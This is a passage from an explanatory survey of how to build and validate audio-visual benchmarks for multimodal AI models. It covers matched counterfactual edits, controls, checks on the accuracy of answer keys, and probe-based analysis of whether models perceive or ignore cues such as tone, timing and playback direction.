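Replacing a bark with a doorbell may also change the audio more than replacing it with another bark. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much each edit changed the clip's spectrogram, a map of a sound's energy across pitch and time. In the 236 soundscapes where the two edits were within 15% of each other in size, the gap was 61.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 53.0 for the smaller Qwen model, close to the gaps for the full set. The size of the acoustic change therefore explains little of the result. All of these target sounds were about 10 decibels louder than the background, so the gap could be smaller for faint sounds.

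### How much of the gap follows from accuracy

A model that is usually right will change its answer often when the correct answer changes and seldom when it stays the same. Much of the gap therefore follows from accuracy alone. Let o, d and s be the model's accuracy on the original, different-kind and same-kind clips. If being right about the original made the model neither more nor less likely to be right about an edited version, the gap would be

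(2o − 1)(d + s − 1).

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this is (2 × 0.882 − 1) × (0.845 + 0.859 − 1) = 0.764 × 0.704 = 0.538. The actual gap is 0.609, and Wang and colleagues report the remainder as 0.072 (0.071 from the rounded figures).

The rest comes from covariance, which measures how much the model's successes on two versions of a clip tend to coincide. Calculating the two change rates separately suggests that this covariance is not extra evidence that the model used the target sound, though it can look like it.

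| Share of answers that change | If successes were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Different kind | 76.4% | 73.2% |
| Same kind | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Gap | 53.8 points | 60.9 points |

The actual gap is wider only because the model changed fewer answers than expected after same-kind replacements. It tended to be right about both barks or wrong about both. This would happen if some soundscapes were harder than others or if the model preferred one option regardless of the sound. A preference for "bark", for example, would make it right about both bark versions and wrong about the doorbell. Such preferences would also explain why it changed slightly fewer answers than expected after different-kind replacements. The other two models show the same pattern.

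The 0.072 therefore reflects how consistent the model's answers are, including its consistent mistakes. A perfect model would have a gap of 1, a reference value of 1 and no remainder. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy is better evidence that it uses the target sound: it answered correctly on 84.5% of the different-kind clips and 85.9% of the same-kind ones.

### When a rival sound matters more than the target

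Another way to test whether a model uses a sound is to delete the sound and check whether the model becomes less confident that it is there. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (Zhang, Li and Du, 2026) shows how this test can mislead. Its method, TRACE (Target-and-Rival Ablation for Counterfactual Evidence), deletes the target sound and, separately, each of the other sounds in the mixture.

In one example, Qwen3-Omni received a recording of a creaking door and footsteps and was asked whether it contained a door creak. The table uses the same margin as Ma and Lin's test. The margin is positive when the model prefers "yes".

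| Sounds in the clip | Correct answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Door creak and footsteps | yes | 3.63 |
| Footsteps only | no | 2.87 |
| Door creak only | yes | 0.88 |

Deleting the creak lowered the margin by 0.75, so a test that deletes only the target would count this as a pass. But deleting the footsteps lowered it by 2.75. The model was more confident of a creak in the clip with only footsteps (a margin of 2.87) than in the clip with only a creak (0.88). A stricter cut-off for "yes" can't fix this, because any cut-off that rejects the footsteps-only clip also rejects the creak-only clip.

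TRACE counts a correct answer as a failure if the margin for the clip without the target is no lower than the margin for some clip that still contains it. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models on 3,456 mixtures of everyday sounds and collected 18,911 correct answers, of which 6.3% failed. For 3.6% of the correct answers, deleting the target did not lower the margin. For another 2.7%, it did, but deleting a rival lowered the margin at least as much. A check that deletes only the target misses this second group, which is 42.5% of the failures. The failure rate ranged from 3.2% to 15.6% across models.

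Zhang and colleagues showed the weakness of the target-only check with an artificial detector that adds up the loudness of all the sounds in a clip. Deleting any sound lowers its score, so it would pass every target-only check even though it cannot distinguish the sound of a door from footsteps. It failed TRACE 45.0% of the time.

Deleting a sound also makes the whole clip quieter, which could lower the margin, so the researchers restored each edited clip to its original loudness. Among answers that were correct at every level tested, the failure rate rose from 5.2% to 8.0% as the target went from five decibels louder than its rivals to five decibels quieter. Without the loudness correction, it rose from 4.9% to 8.4%, so overall loudness explains little of the effect. The choice of rivals did not explain the failures either. On mixtures that three of the models got right with both the old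 and new rivals, the failure rate was 10.8% with the old rivals and 10.6% with the new.

The problem is much smaller for tests that require the answer to change. After the target was deleted, the models still answered "yes" in 27.3% of the cases they had originally got right. All of these cases would fail an ordinary pair test, and they include 89.1% of the TRACE failures. Only about 0.7% of the correct answers passed the pair test but failed TRACE. Zhang and colleagues distinguish errors that a different cut-off could fix from those it could not, which helps with repairing a model, but both kinds give a wrong answer to a user who asks about a creak that isn't there.

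### Traces that give the answer away

An editing trace can inflate pair accuracy if it occurs in only one clip of each pair or more often with one answer than the other. The usual remedy is to give both clips the same trace.

Sethuraman and colleagues removed the sound from both their reversed and their forward clips. If they had silenced only the reversed clips, a model could have identified those clips by the missing sound.

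Faint compression noise can also reveal the direction of playback. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell forward clips from reversed ones using only estimates of motion between frames. On a popular collection of action videos, it was right 98% of the time. About 46% of the videos had black bars around the picture, and compression had left noise in the bars that changed differently when a clip was reversed. When the researchers made the bars completely black, accuracy fell to 90%.

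Camera movement was another giveaway. Wei and colleagues found that the clips the network classified most confidently included groups in which the camera consistently tilted down or zoomed in. Removing the camera's movement lowered accuracy from 88% to 75% on videos that software could stabilise well. Testers can likewise black out the bars and stabilise the picture, or use footage from a fixed camera.

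Compression might also leave a trace, because many formats store a frame partly as changes from earlier frames. Wei and colleagues collected videos in which each frame had been compressed separately, then compressed copies forward or backward with the common H.264 format. The network scored between 58.1% and 59.1% with every combination of training and test versions, so it found no useful trace of the format. This result is not conclusive, since the network received only motion estimates and could have missed traces in the images themselves.

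Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, had already taken several precautions against such traces:

- They chose high-definition videos and shrank the frames, which reduces the blocky patterns left by compression.
- They included 25 clips that people had reversed before uploading them to YouTube, so the site's compression ran in the direction of playback.
- They filmed 13 clips of rolling tennis balls with a camera that compressed each frame separately. Their classifier got the direction right in 12 of them, so it did not need compression traces to do so.

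A tester who reverses existing clips can get part of this protection by compressing the forward and reversed versions again with identical settings.

These traces matter most for models trained on similar clips, because a model has to learn what a trace means before it can use it. Faint noise in a black bar is unlikely to explain a general-purpose model's answers, especially as most such models were near chance at judging playback direction. Traces are a more serious concern when researchers fine-tune a model on reversed clips and then report a large gain.

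Synthetic speech raises the same concern. In HEAR, only the edited clips contain a cloned sentence. Lee and colleagues used a different synthesiser for training, so their trained model could not rely on the quirks of one synthesiser, but it could still have learned features that cloned voices share.

A stronger remedy would be to put a cloned sentence in both clips. In the example of Anna and her cake, the editor would replace her sentence in the original clip with the same sentence spoken by a clone of her voice. The correct answer would stay the same, and a synthetic timbre would no longer distinguish the two clips. Comparing a model's results on the real and cloned originals would also show how much of its difficulty comes from the cloning. If a test uses several synthesisers, each should appear equally often with every answer.

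Reordering a video creates abrupt scene changes where the original is continuous. Models' answers rarely mention these jumps but may still be influenced by them. To control for this, the editor can insert an identical black gap at the same points in both clips. Cutting the original and rejoining it in the same order would not help, because the result would have no visible break.

Xue and colleagues put two seconds of black between forward and reversed copies of a clip in some of their training material. They did this because models usually take one video at a time, but a black gap could also hide unnatural joins. At one frame per second, though, each gap takes up about two of the frames the model receives.

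### Controls for shuffled frames and swapped soundtracks

Shuffling disturbs the entire video, so the simplest control with an equal disturbance is the same shuffled clip paired with a question that doesn't depend on order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) reports results that allow this comparison for two families of open models on TempCompass. The table shows how many accuracy points the models gained from seeing the full video instead of a single frame, and how many they lost when the video's frames were shuffled.

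| Question about | Molmo2: gain from full video | Molmo2: loss from shuffling | Qwen3-VL: gain from full video | Qwen3-VL: loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changing attribute, such as colour | 46 | 37 | 52 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 33 | 21 | 30 |
| Direction | 17 | 14 | 19 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Which action takes place | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Shuffling lowered both families' scores by at least 30 points on questions about order and changing attributes, but by only one point on questions about which action takes place. The large drops are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to process shuffled video.

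The action questions are a weak control, though, because models answered about half of them correctly with blank frames, when guessing would score 29%. The answers hardly depend on the video, so damaging it can't lower accuracy much. Speed questions are a better control because they require several frames but little information about their order. Even on these questions, accuracy could fall by only 11 points.

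The alternative is to keep the question and change the shuffle. In a video of someone cutting, cooking and serving vegetables, the editor could shuffle the frames within each action but leave the actions in order. The video would look jumbled, but "serve" would still be the last action. If a model fails on this version too, its errors on the fully shuffled video may come from the jumbled frames rather than the lost order of events. The two edits are only approximately equal in size, because frames move less far than in a full shuffle.

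Researchers can create an exactly matched control for reversal in open models, because they can alter the position numbers attached to frames. Rahman made two reversed versions of a clip and, in one of them, changed the position numbers to indicate the original order. Both versions contain the same images in the same sequence, so only the numbers can explain a difference between the answers. Molmo2 described the reversed events correctly when the numbers matched the sequence, but described the original events when they did not.

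For a soundtrack swap, the control is a soundtrack from another video of the same kind of event. A man's fall could get the sound of someone else's fall, with the thud timed to his impact, so that the correct answer is still a thud. The two replacement soundtracks should have similar loudness, background noise and recording quality, and the editor should blend them in the same way.

This control would make THUD's swap scores easier to interpret. Suppose a model reports a mismatch when the video of the man falling is paired with audio from a tennis match. If it also reports one when the audio comes from the other man's fall, it may be reacting to a change in room or recording quality. If it reports a mismatch only with the tennis audio, it is much more likely to be reacting to the kind of sound.

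Testers should also run the unedited clip several times if the model's replies vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues include such a baseline for text, and it shows how often answers change when the input stays the same. They also recommend comparing the model's probabilities, when available, as well as its final answers. A fall from 95% to 85% confidence in "yes" doesn't change the answer, but it can still show whether the edit had more effect than its control.

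## Checking that the answer key is right

Even in a well-controlled comparison, a model that uses the cue correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong, and scoring in pairs magnifies the loss. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong at random, a perfect model passes only about 90% of pairs (0.95²) and 81% of instances with four answers, such as TimeBlind's (0.95⁴).

The label on an edited clip combines three claims: the editor made the intended change, the question now has the stated answer, and a person can perceive the difference. Any of them can be false while the other two are true. Two of the examples below use the invented conversation between Anna, Ben and Clara.

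| Claim | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|
| The editor made the intended change | Ben's cloned voice is supposed to say "I brought a cake", but the synthesiser adds an "um". The answer is still right and the new voice is clear, but the clips now differ in their words as well as in the voice. |
| The question has the stated answer | The question is how many people mention coffee, and Anna and Clara each do so once. Giving Anna's sentence to Ben leaves the answer at two, however clear his voice is. Giving it to Clara would lower the answer to one. |
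| A person can perceive the difference | An editor delays a soundtrack by 0.05 seconds. The sound really is late, but viewers don't notice. |

### Did the edit work?

Lee and colleagues used two automatic checks on the cloned sentences in HEAR. In the first, they transcribed each clone with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. They accepted only clones with a rate of zero.

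For their training clips, they accepted any rate below 0.1. That threshold also rules out every error in sentences of up to ten words, but an 11-word sentence can pass with one wrong word (1/11 is about 0.09). One word can reverse an answer, so the stricter rule is better for a test. It will also discard some good clones, because recognisers make mistakes even with natural speech, but this makes the benchmark smaller without adding errors to its answer key.

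The second check is whether the cloned voice resembles the one it imitates. A neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker, and the clone's list must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original sample's. When Lee and colleagues used the same synthesiser to produce 1,000 spoken questions for another test, 207 failed the similarity check.

A fixed threshold compares the clone only with the person it is meant to sound like, but a listener answering a question about who said what has to tell Ben from Anna and Clara. A clone with a similarity of 0.72 to Ben would pass even if its similarity to Anna were 0.75. Requiring the clone to be more similar to Ben than to anyone else in the conversation would prevent this.

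Human reviewers provided some protection against such cases. They played both clips of each pair and confirmed that the new voice sounded like the person in the sample. They also rejected pairs with mispronunciations, breaks in rhythm at the join or sudden changes in sound quality, even if every word had passed the Whisper check.

Neither automatic check works for tone of voice, where the words and the speaker stay the same. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests whether audio-language models that judge the replies of spoken assistants respond to a user's tone. In one task, a synthetic user becomes frustrated at one of two points in a conversation of about ten turns, and the better reply addresses the cause of the frustration. For the turns where tone matters, the researchers generated several versions and kept the best one that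 passed a check based on measurements such as pitch and speaking rate, together with scores from emotion2vec, a model that recognises emotion in speech.

This removes versions in which the synthesiser clearly ignored the instruction, but a classifier is an imperfect substitute for a listener. The classifier that Corrêa and colleagues tested was right only half the time on the synthetic emotions in EMIS. Keeping the version with the best score may also favour exaggerated tones, which are easier to classify than the way most people sound when annoyed.

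### Is the stated answer correct?

A correctly edited clip can still have a wrong answer in the key, often because of an error in the original material. A program writes HEAR's questions from existing recordings' transcripts, which identify each speaker by name or number. If a transcript attributes a sentence to the wrong person, the program writes a wrong answer for the unedited clip, and possibly for the edited one too.

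People had already checked these transcripts, but Lee and colleagues still found sentences that started or ended a word too early or late, missing interjections, and overlapping speech attributed to the wrong speaker. Their reviewers rejected any question that differed from the audio by even one word, had more than one defensible answer, or needed information from outside the clip. Only about a third of all the questions the program had written, including those without an edited clip, passed.

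The reviewers were eight of the study's authors, who had the transcript and all the answer options on screen while they listened. This setup is a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't show how well ordinary listeners would answer from the sound alone.

For TimeBlind, Li and colleagues gave these jobs to different people. Ten people filmed videos, eight others reviewed the finished instances, and another four took the test. Two reviewers examined each instance independently, and both had to approve every part of it. They checked that the two clips had the same static content and differed only in the intended aspect of timing, and that the questions were clear and the answers correct.

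The reviewers agreed on 94.3% of their judgements. Some of that agreement would occur even if they approved items at random. If both approve nearly everything, they will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer approves. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.835. If this and the observed agreement of 0.943 come from the same table of judgements, then 1 − pₑ = (1 − 0.943)/(1 − 0.835) = 0.345, so chance agreement was about 65%. The reviewers' agreement exceeded chance by about 29 percentage points, out of a possible 35.

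The same figures are enough to roughly reconstruct the table. If both reviewers approved equally often, a chance agreement of 65% means each approved about 78% of items, since 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.65.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 75% | 3% |
| First reviewer rejects | 3% | 19% |

If these are judgements of whole instances, Li and colleagues needed about 800 candidates to get 600, so about a quarter failed even though the people who filmed them had written instructions. The review took 62.2 hours, which would be 2.3 minutes per reviewer for each candidate. This fits the two to three minutes they report, so the reconstruction is plausible.

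Kappa depends on how often reviewers approve items, so kappa values are tricky to compare. The reviewers agreed 93.7% of the time on questions about how several events relate, with a kappa of 0.81. They agreed slightly less often (93.4%) on questions about how an event takes place, such as its speed or force, but kappa was higher, at 0.84, because they approved fewer of these items and less of their agreement could come from chance.

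A high kappa also doesn't show that the answers are right, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. And since Li and colleagues dropped every disputed instance, the 94.3% describes the review process rather than the finished benchmark. The four test takers' results are better evidence. They answered all four trials correctly in 98.2% of instances, so they disagreed with the key in at most 11 of the 600.

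People could score this well overall even if there were a problem with one kind of question. Reviewers compared the two clips of a pair, so they could easily tell which push was gentler, but a test taker watched one clip and had to decide whether the push was gentle by some absolute standard. Li and colleagues acknowledge that force and size of movement are partly a matter of judgement. The benchmark has only 18 instances about force, so if all 11 failures were among them, people would have failed most of the force instances and still scored at least 98% overall. Human scores for each kind of question would show whether this happened.

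### Differences that people miss

An answer key can be correct even when the difference between clips is hard to perceive. With reversed playback, for example, the editor knows for certain which clips run backwards, but a viewer often can't tell. In the human experiment behind AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, people judged the direction of back-and-forth movements correctly only 61.1% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. For the other kinds of motion, accuracy was between 81.3% and 85.1%. Matta and colleagues therefore dropped all 148 clips with back-and-forth movement, which raised average human accuracy from 77.6% to about 89%.

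Matta and colleagues describe the remaining clips as ones on which people clearly agreed. But the original experiment had 360 clips, and removing 148 leaves the 212 in the benchmark, so they don't appear to have removed any others for low agreement. Some of the 212 may still be ambiguous, since people missed about one in five of the reversals in that set.

A stricter filter would apply to each clip separately. With ten viewers per clip, a tester could require at least nine to be right in each direction. Ten people who were all guessing would meet that threshold for one direction about 1% of the time. Both directions matter because someone who always answers "forward" is right about every forward clip. The tester would then need new participants to measure human accuracy, because the original viewers' answers helped to choose the clips and their score on those clips would be too high.

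Delayed soundtracks have a more precise limit. According to the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.1359 (1998), television viewers start to notice a mismatch when the sound is about 0.045 seconds early or 0.125 seconds late. People probably tolerate late sound better because they are used to it. Sound from 40 metres away arrives about 0.12 seconds after the light does.

A typical viewer will therefore notice a sound that is 0.1 seconds early but not one that is 0.1 seconds late. A model that fails to detect the 0.1-second delay does no worse than that viewer, although the answer key correctly labels the clip as out of sync. The two-second shifts in THUD are far above both limits. Tests with smaller offsets should report results for early and late sounds separately.

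Tone of voice has no such standard limit, and people differ widely in how well they judge it. Miller and colleagues' simpler task uses 189 sentences, each spoken in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. A listener hears one version and chooses which of two replies suits it. Five people scored between 62% and 100% on a sample of these clips. On the longer conversations, five people scored between 88% and 92%.

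The listener who scored 100% shows that the clips in that sample can be answered as the key expects. The 62% is harder to interpret because the listener may have missed the emotion, or heard it and preferred the other reply. For example, one person might want a cheerful reply to a sad remark and another might find it tactless. Asking listeners to name the emotion as well as choose the reply would separate these explanations. A listener would also have to judge about 67 clips before 62% could be reliably distinguished from guessing.

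Miller and colleagues suspect that the listeners' backgrounds explain the variation, and note that the sample is small. Because the listeners' scores vary so widely, how a model compares with people depends heavily on which listener it is compared with. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in this format, scored 65.3%, three points above the weakest listener and 35 points below the strongest.

### First labels from a model that is also tested

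Checking every clip by hand is slow, so some researchers have a model write the first version of the labels. For THUD, Wen and colleagues needed to know when something visible happened in each video and when its sound occurred. They obtained these times in three steps:

1. Gemini received the video with its sound. It picked the most noticeable event that made a sound, described it, and gave one time for the picture and one for the sound.
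2. GPT and Claude received still frames in order, along with Gemini's description, and located the event. The researchers accepted the visual time automatically if the three models were within 0.8 seconds of each other or chose overlapping sections of the video.
3. A person listened to the soundtrack and checked that the sound occurred within 0.5 seconds of Gemini's time.

When the models disagreed about a video, people reviewed it and either corrected the times or discarded it. Wen and colleagues also required each video to have a clear moment of impact or contact, a sound that music or speech did not drown out, and an unambiguous answer after each edit.

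Gemini is also one of the models that THUD tests, but this is only a limited concern because Gemini did not decide the most important answers. A muted clip is silent whatever Gemini wrote about the original, so the answer key can't favour Gemini on those clips. The direction of a shift likewise depends on the edit.

However, Gemini influenced which videos entered the test. It could answer "uncertain" if it could not locate an event, and videos where it gave the wrong time were more likely to need correction or to drop out. The remaining videos may therefore be ones whose events Gemini can easily locate, which could help its score on timing, where it had the clearest lead over the other models. The checks also depended partly on Gemini, since GPT and Claude looked for the event it had chosen and the human listener started from its estimate. Comparing the models' scores on videos that passed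 automatically with their scores on videos that people had to correct would show whether this selection matters. Having another model write the first labels for half of the videos would be a better test.

The time limits also restrict how small a shift can be labeled reliably. If the visual time is off by 0.8 seconds and the sound time by 0.5 seconds in the opposite direction, a source video whose sound is already 1.3 seconds late could appear to be in sync. Moving its soundtrack two seconds earlier would make the sound early, matching the key, but moving it only half a second earlier would leave the sound late while the key labeled it early.

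### Sounds that nobody listed

A key can also be wrong because the original label is incomplete. VGGSound, a widely used collection of video clips, gives each clip a single label, such as a type of animal call or a musical instrument. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) re-annotated its test clips for *VGGSounder* and found that many labels were incomplete, some categories overlapped, and some labelled things were only audible or only visible. VGGSounder allows several labels per clip and records whether each applies to the sound, the picture or both.

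Missing labels are a particular problem for questions about absent sounds. If a clip's only label is "dog barking", a program might write the question "Is anyone speaking?" with the answer "no". But there may be an unlabeled voice in the background, and a model that reports it would appear to have invented it. If one in ten of the supposedly absent sounds is really there, a perfect model scores 90% on those questions and appears to hallucinate on the other 10%.

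A sound missing from a clip's labels may not affect other questions about that clip. Wen and colleagues tested timing on clips from VGGSound Sync, and an unlisted voice doesn't change how far an editor moved the soundtrack. Testers who need to know everything in a clip can build it from separate recordings, as Wang and colleagues did with their soundscapes, but they still have to check that each recording contains only the intended sound.

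### Does an answer fixed by the edit need human confirmation?

Miller and colleagues argue that the way they construct their clips determines the correct answers, and they use listeners only as a check. There is a good case for this, because a program can confirm that a muted track contains only zeros at least as reliably as any listener. Relying on people's judgments can also introduce errors into a correct key. In the original experiment on reversed playback, participants often mistook reversed clips for forward ones, so a majority vote would have labeled some reversed clips "forward".

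If testers keep only the clips that people find easy, the human score will be inflated, and the gap between people and models will look larger than it would on ordinary recordings. Testers would also discard clips with differences that a model might detect but people can't, such as a delay of 0.05 seconds, even though correct answers on those clips would show that the model used the timing.

The argument is weaker when a synthesiser produces the edit, because the result may not match the instruction. For example, a voice that was meant to sound angry may not. People often failed to recognise the intended emotion in the EMIS clips, and HEAR's reviewers looked for faulty clones even among those with perfect transcripts. In such cases the construction determines the right answer only if the edit works, so someone still has to check that it did.

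If people can't hear the anger in a sentence, a model's failure to detect it is poor evidence that the model doesn't use tone. Confirming that people can perceive the cue is therefore more important for interpreting a model's failures than its successes.

The most useful way to check the key is to let the edit determine each answer and have people who haven't seen the key take the test, one clip at a time. If they disagree with the key, the tester checks the clip for a faulty edit or a bad question. If the tester finds neither, the clip keeps its answer but goes into a separate group of clips that people find unclear. Testers can then report model scores for both groups, so that readers don't mistake a limit of human hearing for an error in the key.

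Large benchmarks have too many clips to check every one this way. TimeBlind's reviewers each spent about 2.3 minutes on a set of four clip-and-question combinations. At that pace, having two people check each of the 55,000 questions in *Minimal Video Pairs* would take over 1,000 hours of work. Checking a random sample takes much less time and still gives an upper limit on the error rate. If careful checkers find no errors in n labels, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 labels without an error put it below 1%. Testers should draw a separate sample for each kind of edit, because correct labels on muted clips provide no evidence about the labels on angry voices.

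## Whether a cue was missed, or perceived and overruled

Suppose someone speaks in an angry voice, listeners agree that it sounds angry, and a model still answers "neutral". It is natural to conclude that the model ignores tone, but that description fits several different failures:

- The audio encoder discards the anger, so the language model never receives it.
- The language model receives the anger, but the neutral words or a habit of giving one answer has more influence.
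- The model can name the anger when asked, but does not apply it to the task, such as choosing a suitable reply.

A better encoder helps only if the current one loses the information, and changes to the language model cannot restore what the encoder has discarded.

### Three tests of the same clip

In their August 2026 audit of models that judge spoken assistants, Miller and colleagues separated these failures using only the models' behaviour, giving each model three tests on every clip.

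| Test | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The clip | Name the user's emotion |
| Reply choice | The emotion in writing and two replies | Pick the reply that suits the emotion |
| Judgement | The clip and two replies | Pick the reply that suits the way the user spoke |

Three tests with two outcomes each give eight patterns. These are the most informative:

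| Perception | Reply choice | Judgement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | pass | fail | The model did not recognise the tone |
| pass | fail | fail | It recognised the tone but could not tell which reply suits it |
| pass | pass | fail | It has both skills but did not combine them |
| fail | pass | pass | It got the right answer by some other route, or by luck |
| pass | pass | pass | It probably used the tone |

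Miller and colleagues call it a Potemkin failure when a model passes the tests of both skills but still judges a clip wrongly. On single sentences, this happened on 26% of clips for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Of the clips on which Gemini 3 Pro passed both skill tests, it misjudged 26%. The two Gemini 3 Pro figures imply that it passed all three tests on about 54% of clips. GPT-4o passed all three on 37%, and more of its failures began with perception.

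A model that never used the tone and guessed between the two replies would misjudge 50% of the clips on which it had both skills. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, misjudged 51%. Gemini 3 Pro misjudged 26%, which is what we'd expect if it used the tone on about half of these clips and guessed on the rest.

The same data show that a correct answer proves little. GPT-4o picked the right reply for about 54% of clips but passed all three tests on only 37%. On the other 17% of clips, nearly a third of those it answered correctly, it failed to name the emotion, to match a stated emotion to a reply, or both.

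In the longer conversations, where the user becomes frustrated partway through, Gemini 3 Pro passed all three tests only 31% of the time, and apparent shortcuts were more common. Some of these may not be shortcuts, because the perception test required a model to name the user's emotion correctly at every turn, while the right reply depends only on when and why the frustration began. A model could get one irrelevant turn wrong, fail the test, and still choose the reply for the right reason.

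Miller and colleagues also repeated the single-sentence tests with human recordings. Each model showed much the same mix of patterns as with synthetic speech (a rank correlation above 0.9), so the synthetic voices probably did not cause the failures. The audit includes no model released in the second half of 2026.

### One clip or two

Gemini 3 Pro did much better when it could compare two clips. Given one clip and two replies, it chose correctly 55.2% of the time. Given both versions of the sentence and asked to match each to a reply, it was right 84.3% of the time. Chance is 50% in both formats. Prompting it to focus on emotion and prosody raised the scores to 65.3% and 91.0% but left most of the gap between the two formats. GPT-4o gained little from the second clip, rising from 54.2% to 57.1%, which is consistent with its greater difficulty with perception.

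Miller and colleagues conclude that Gemini can judge tone but often fails to do so when it receives one clip. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, because comparing two clips is easier than judging one alone. Signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, predicts that an unbiased observer who gets a share Φ(z) of comparisons right will get Φ(z/√2) of single judgements right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 84.3% on comparisons, z is about 1.01, which predicts 76% on single clips. The ease of comparison therefore accounts for roughly eight of the 29 points.

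A preference for one of the replies could explain much of the rest. This preference would pull the score on single clips towards 50%, but it cancels out in the matching format, where each reply must be paired with one of the clips.

Miller and colleagues tried to rule this out by having another language model rate the replies, and they reported that the two replies in a pair were balanced in quality. But in their figures, the replies in a typical pair differed by a full point out of five on relevance and on naturalness. Differences that large could easily create a preference. Pair accuracy would help distinguish such a preference from guessing.

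### What a probe finds in a video model

To locate a failure inside a model, researchers need its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. This limits them to open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to predict something about the clip, such as whether it is playing backwards. If the probe succeeds on new clips, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form.

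Sethuraman and colleagues trained probes for playback direction at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing would score 50%.

| Stage | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image encoder | 73.1% |
| Projector (converts the encoder's output for the language model) | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% |

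They did the same for four kinds of camera movement, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% at every later stage. They conclude that the model never encodes camera movement, but does encode playback direction and later overrides it with expectations about how events unfold.

The probe results don't fully support either conclusion. The encoder's 73.1% is doubtful evidence that the model had worked out the direction of playback. Sethuraman and colleagues inspected this encoder and found that it merges neighbouring frames in pairs and otherwise processes each moment separately, so it cannot compare the start of a clip with the end. But their probe received a summary of every moment in order and could make that comparison itself. Its success shows that the evidence survives in the frames, but not whether the model ever combined it.

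Probes on other models fit this interpretation. Rahman found that frame order was barely readable where frames enter the language models of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, but became readable across the middle layers.

The drop between layers 9 and 18 of Qwen2.5-VL is also ambiguous, because Sethuraman and colleagues probed only the last visual token in the language model. Information about direction might disappear from that token because the model has discarded it or has already passed it to the question tokens.

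Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, found evidence of such a transfer in the same model. When they blocked the question's tokens from drawing on the video in a few layers at a time, the probability of the correct answer to questions about time fell most around layer 15. When they discarded all the video tokens from layer 20 onwards, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% normally. The information needed to answer had evidently been transferred out of the video tokens by layer 20. A probe on one of those tokens after that layer could therefore fail even if the model answered correctly.

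The claim that camera movement is "never encoded" is also too strong. Sethuraman and colleagues describe 39.3% as barely above chance, but with a few hundred test clips, the difference from chance would be well outside sampling error. A linear probe can also miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly.

Their best evidence for an encoding failure comes from a different test, in which they drew a coloured line that continued from one frame into another and asked the model which region it connected to. The model succeeded when the line stayed within one moment of the video, but failed whenever it crossed between moments that the encoder processes separately. Making the line up to ten pixels wide didn't help, so the model didn't fail because the line was too faint.

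The strongest evidence of overruling also does not rely on a probe. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced a video with random noise and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The divergence was 1.98 with a neutral prompt but 0.10 with a prompt that asserted an answer, so in the second case the model's output was nearly the same for a real video as for noise. The encoder processes the video identically under both prompts, so the video must lose its influence in the language model. The result comes from a single model, but only the prompt changed between the two conditions.

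### Tone that is readable but has little effect

*Represented but Ignored* traces how four open models process tone of voice. It uses recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. Probes first test whether the audio encoder's output still contains information about tone. The logit lens then applies the model's own word-choosing step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows which answer is most likely at that layer.

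The study compares these internal results with the model's actual answers under three conditions: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with the tone stated in writing. If b, a and r are the scores in these conditions, the recording's contribution is

(a − b) / (r − b).

For example, if a model scores 40% from the transcript, 60% from the recording and 90% when told the tone, the recording provides 20 of the 50 possible points of improvement, or 40%. The table gives this percentage for each model.

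| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D recordings | Emotion, VESUS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded (in its training data) | 59% |

The low scores have different causes. Phi-4's audio encoder loses much of the emotion before it reaches the language model, so the model largely missed the cue in both of its emotion results. Qwen2.5-Omni receives the emotion in the VESUS recordings but represents it only weakly in its later layers. The study classifies seven of the other results as underuse, where the later layers favour the right category but the answers don't fully reflect it. The remaining result, Audio Flamingo 3's 92% on CREMA-D, is close to what the model achieves when told the emotion.

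DeSTA2.5's 0% is the most striking case because its activations separated questions from statements perfectly. It still answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt gave the tone in writing.

For the other models, underuse may not explain the whole shortfall. A written label is clearer than a voice, and people misjudge emotion in recordings, so even a model that used tone as well as possible would rarely reach 100%. The evidence is also weaker for intonation than for emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 3, a probe could extract only 0.23 to 0.41 bits about whether a recording was a question, out of a possible 1 bit.

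### Changing the activations directly

A probe or logit lens can find information that has no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes. *Represented but Ignored* does this in two ways:

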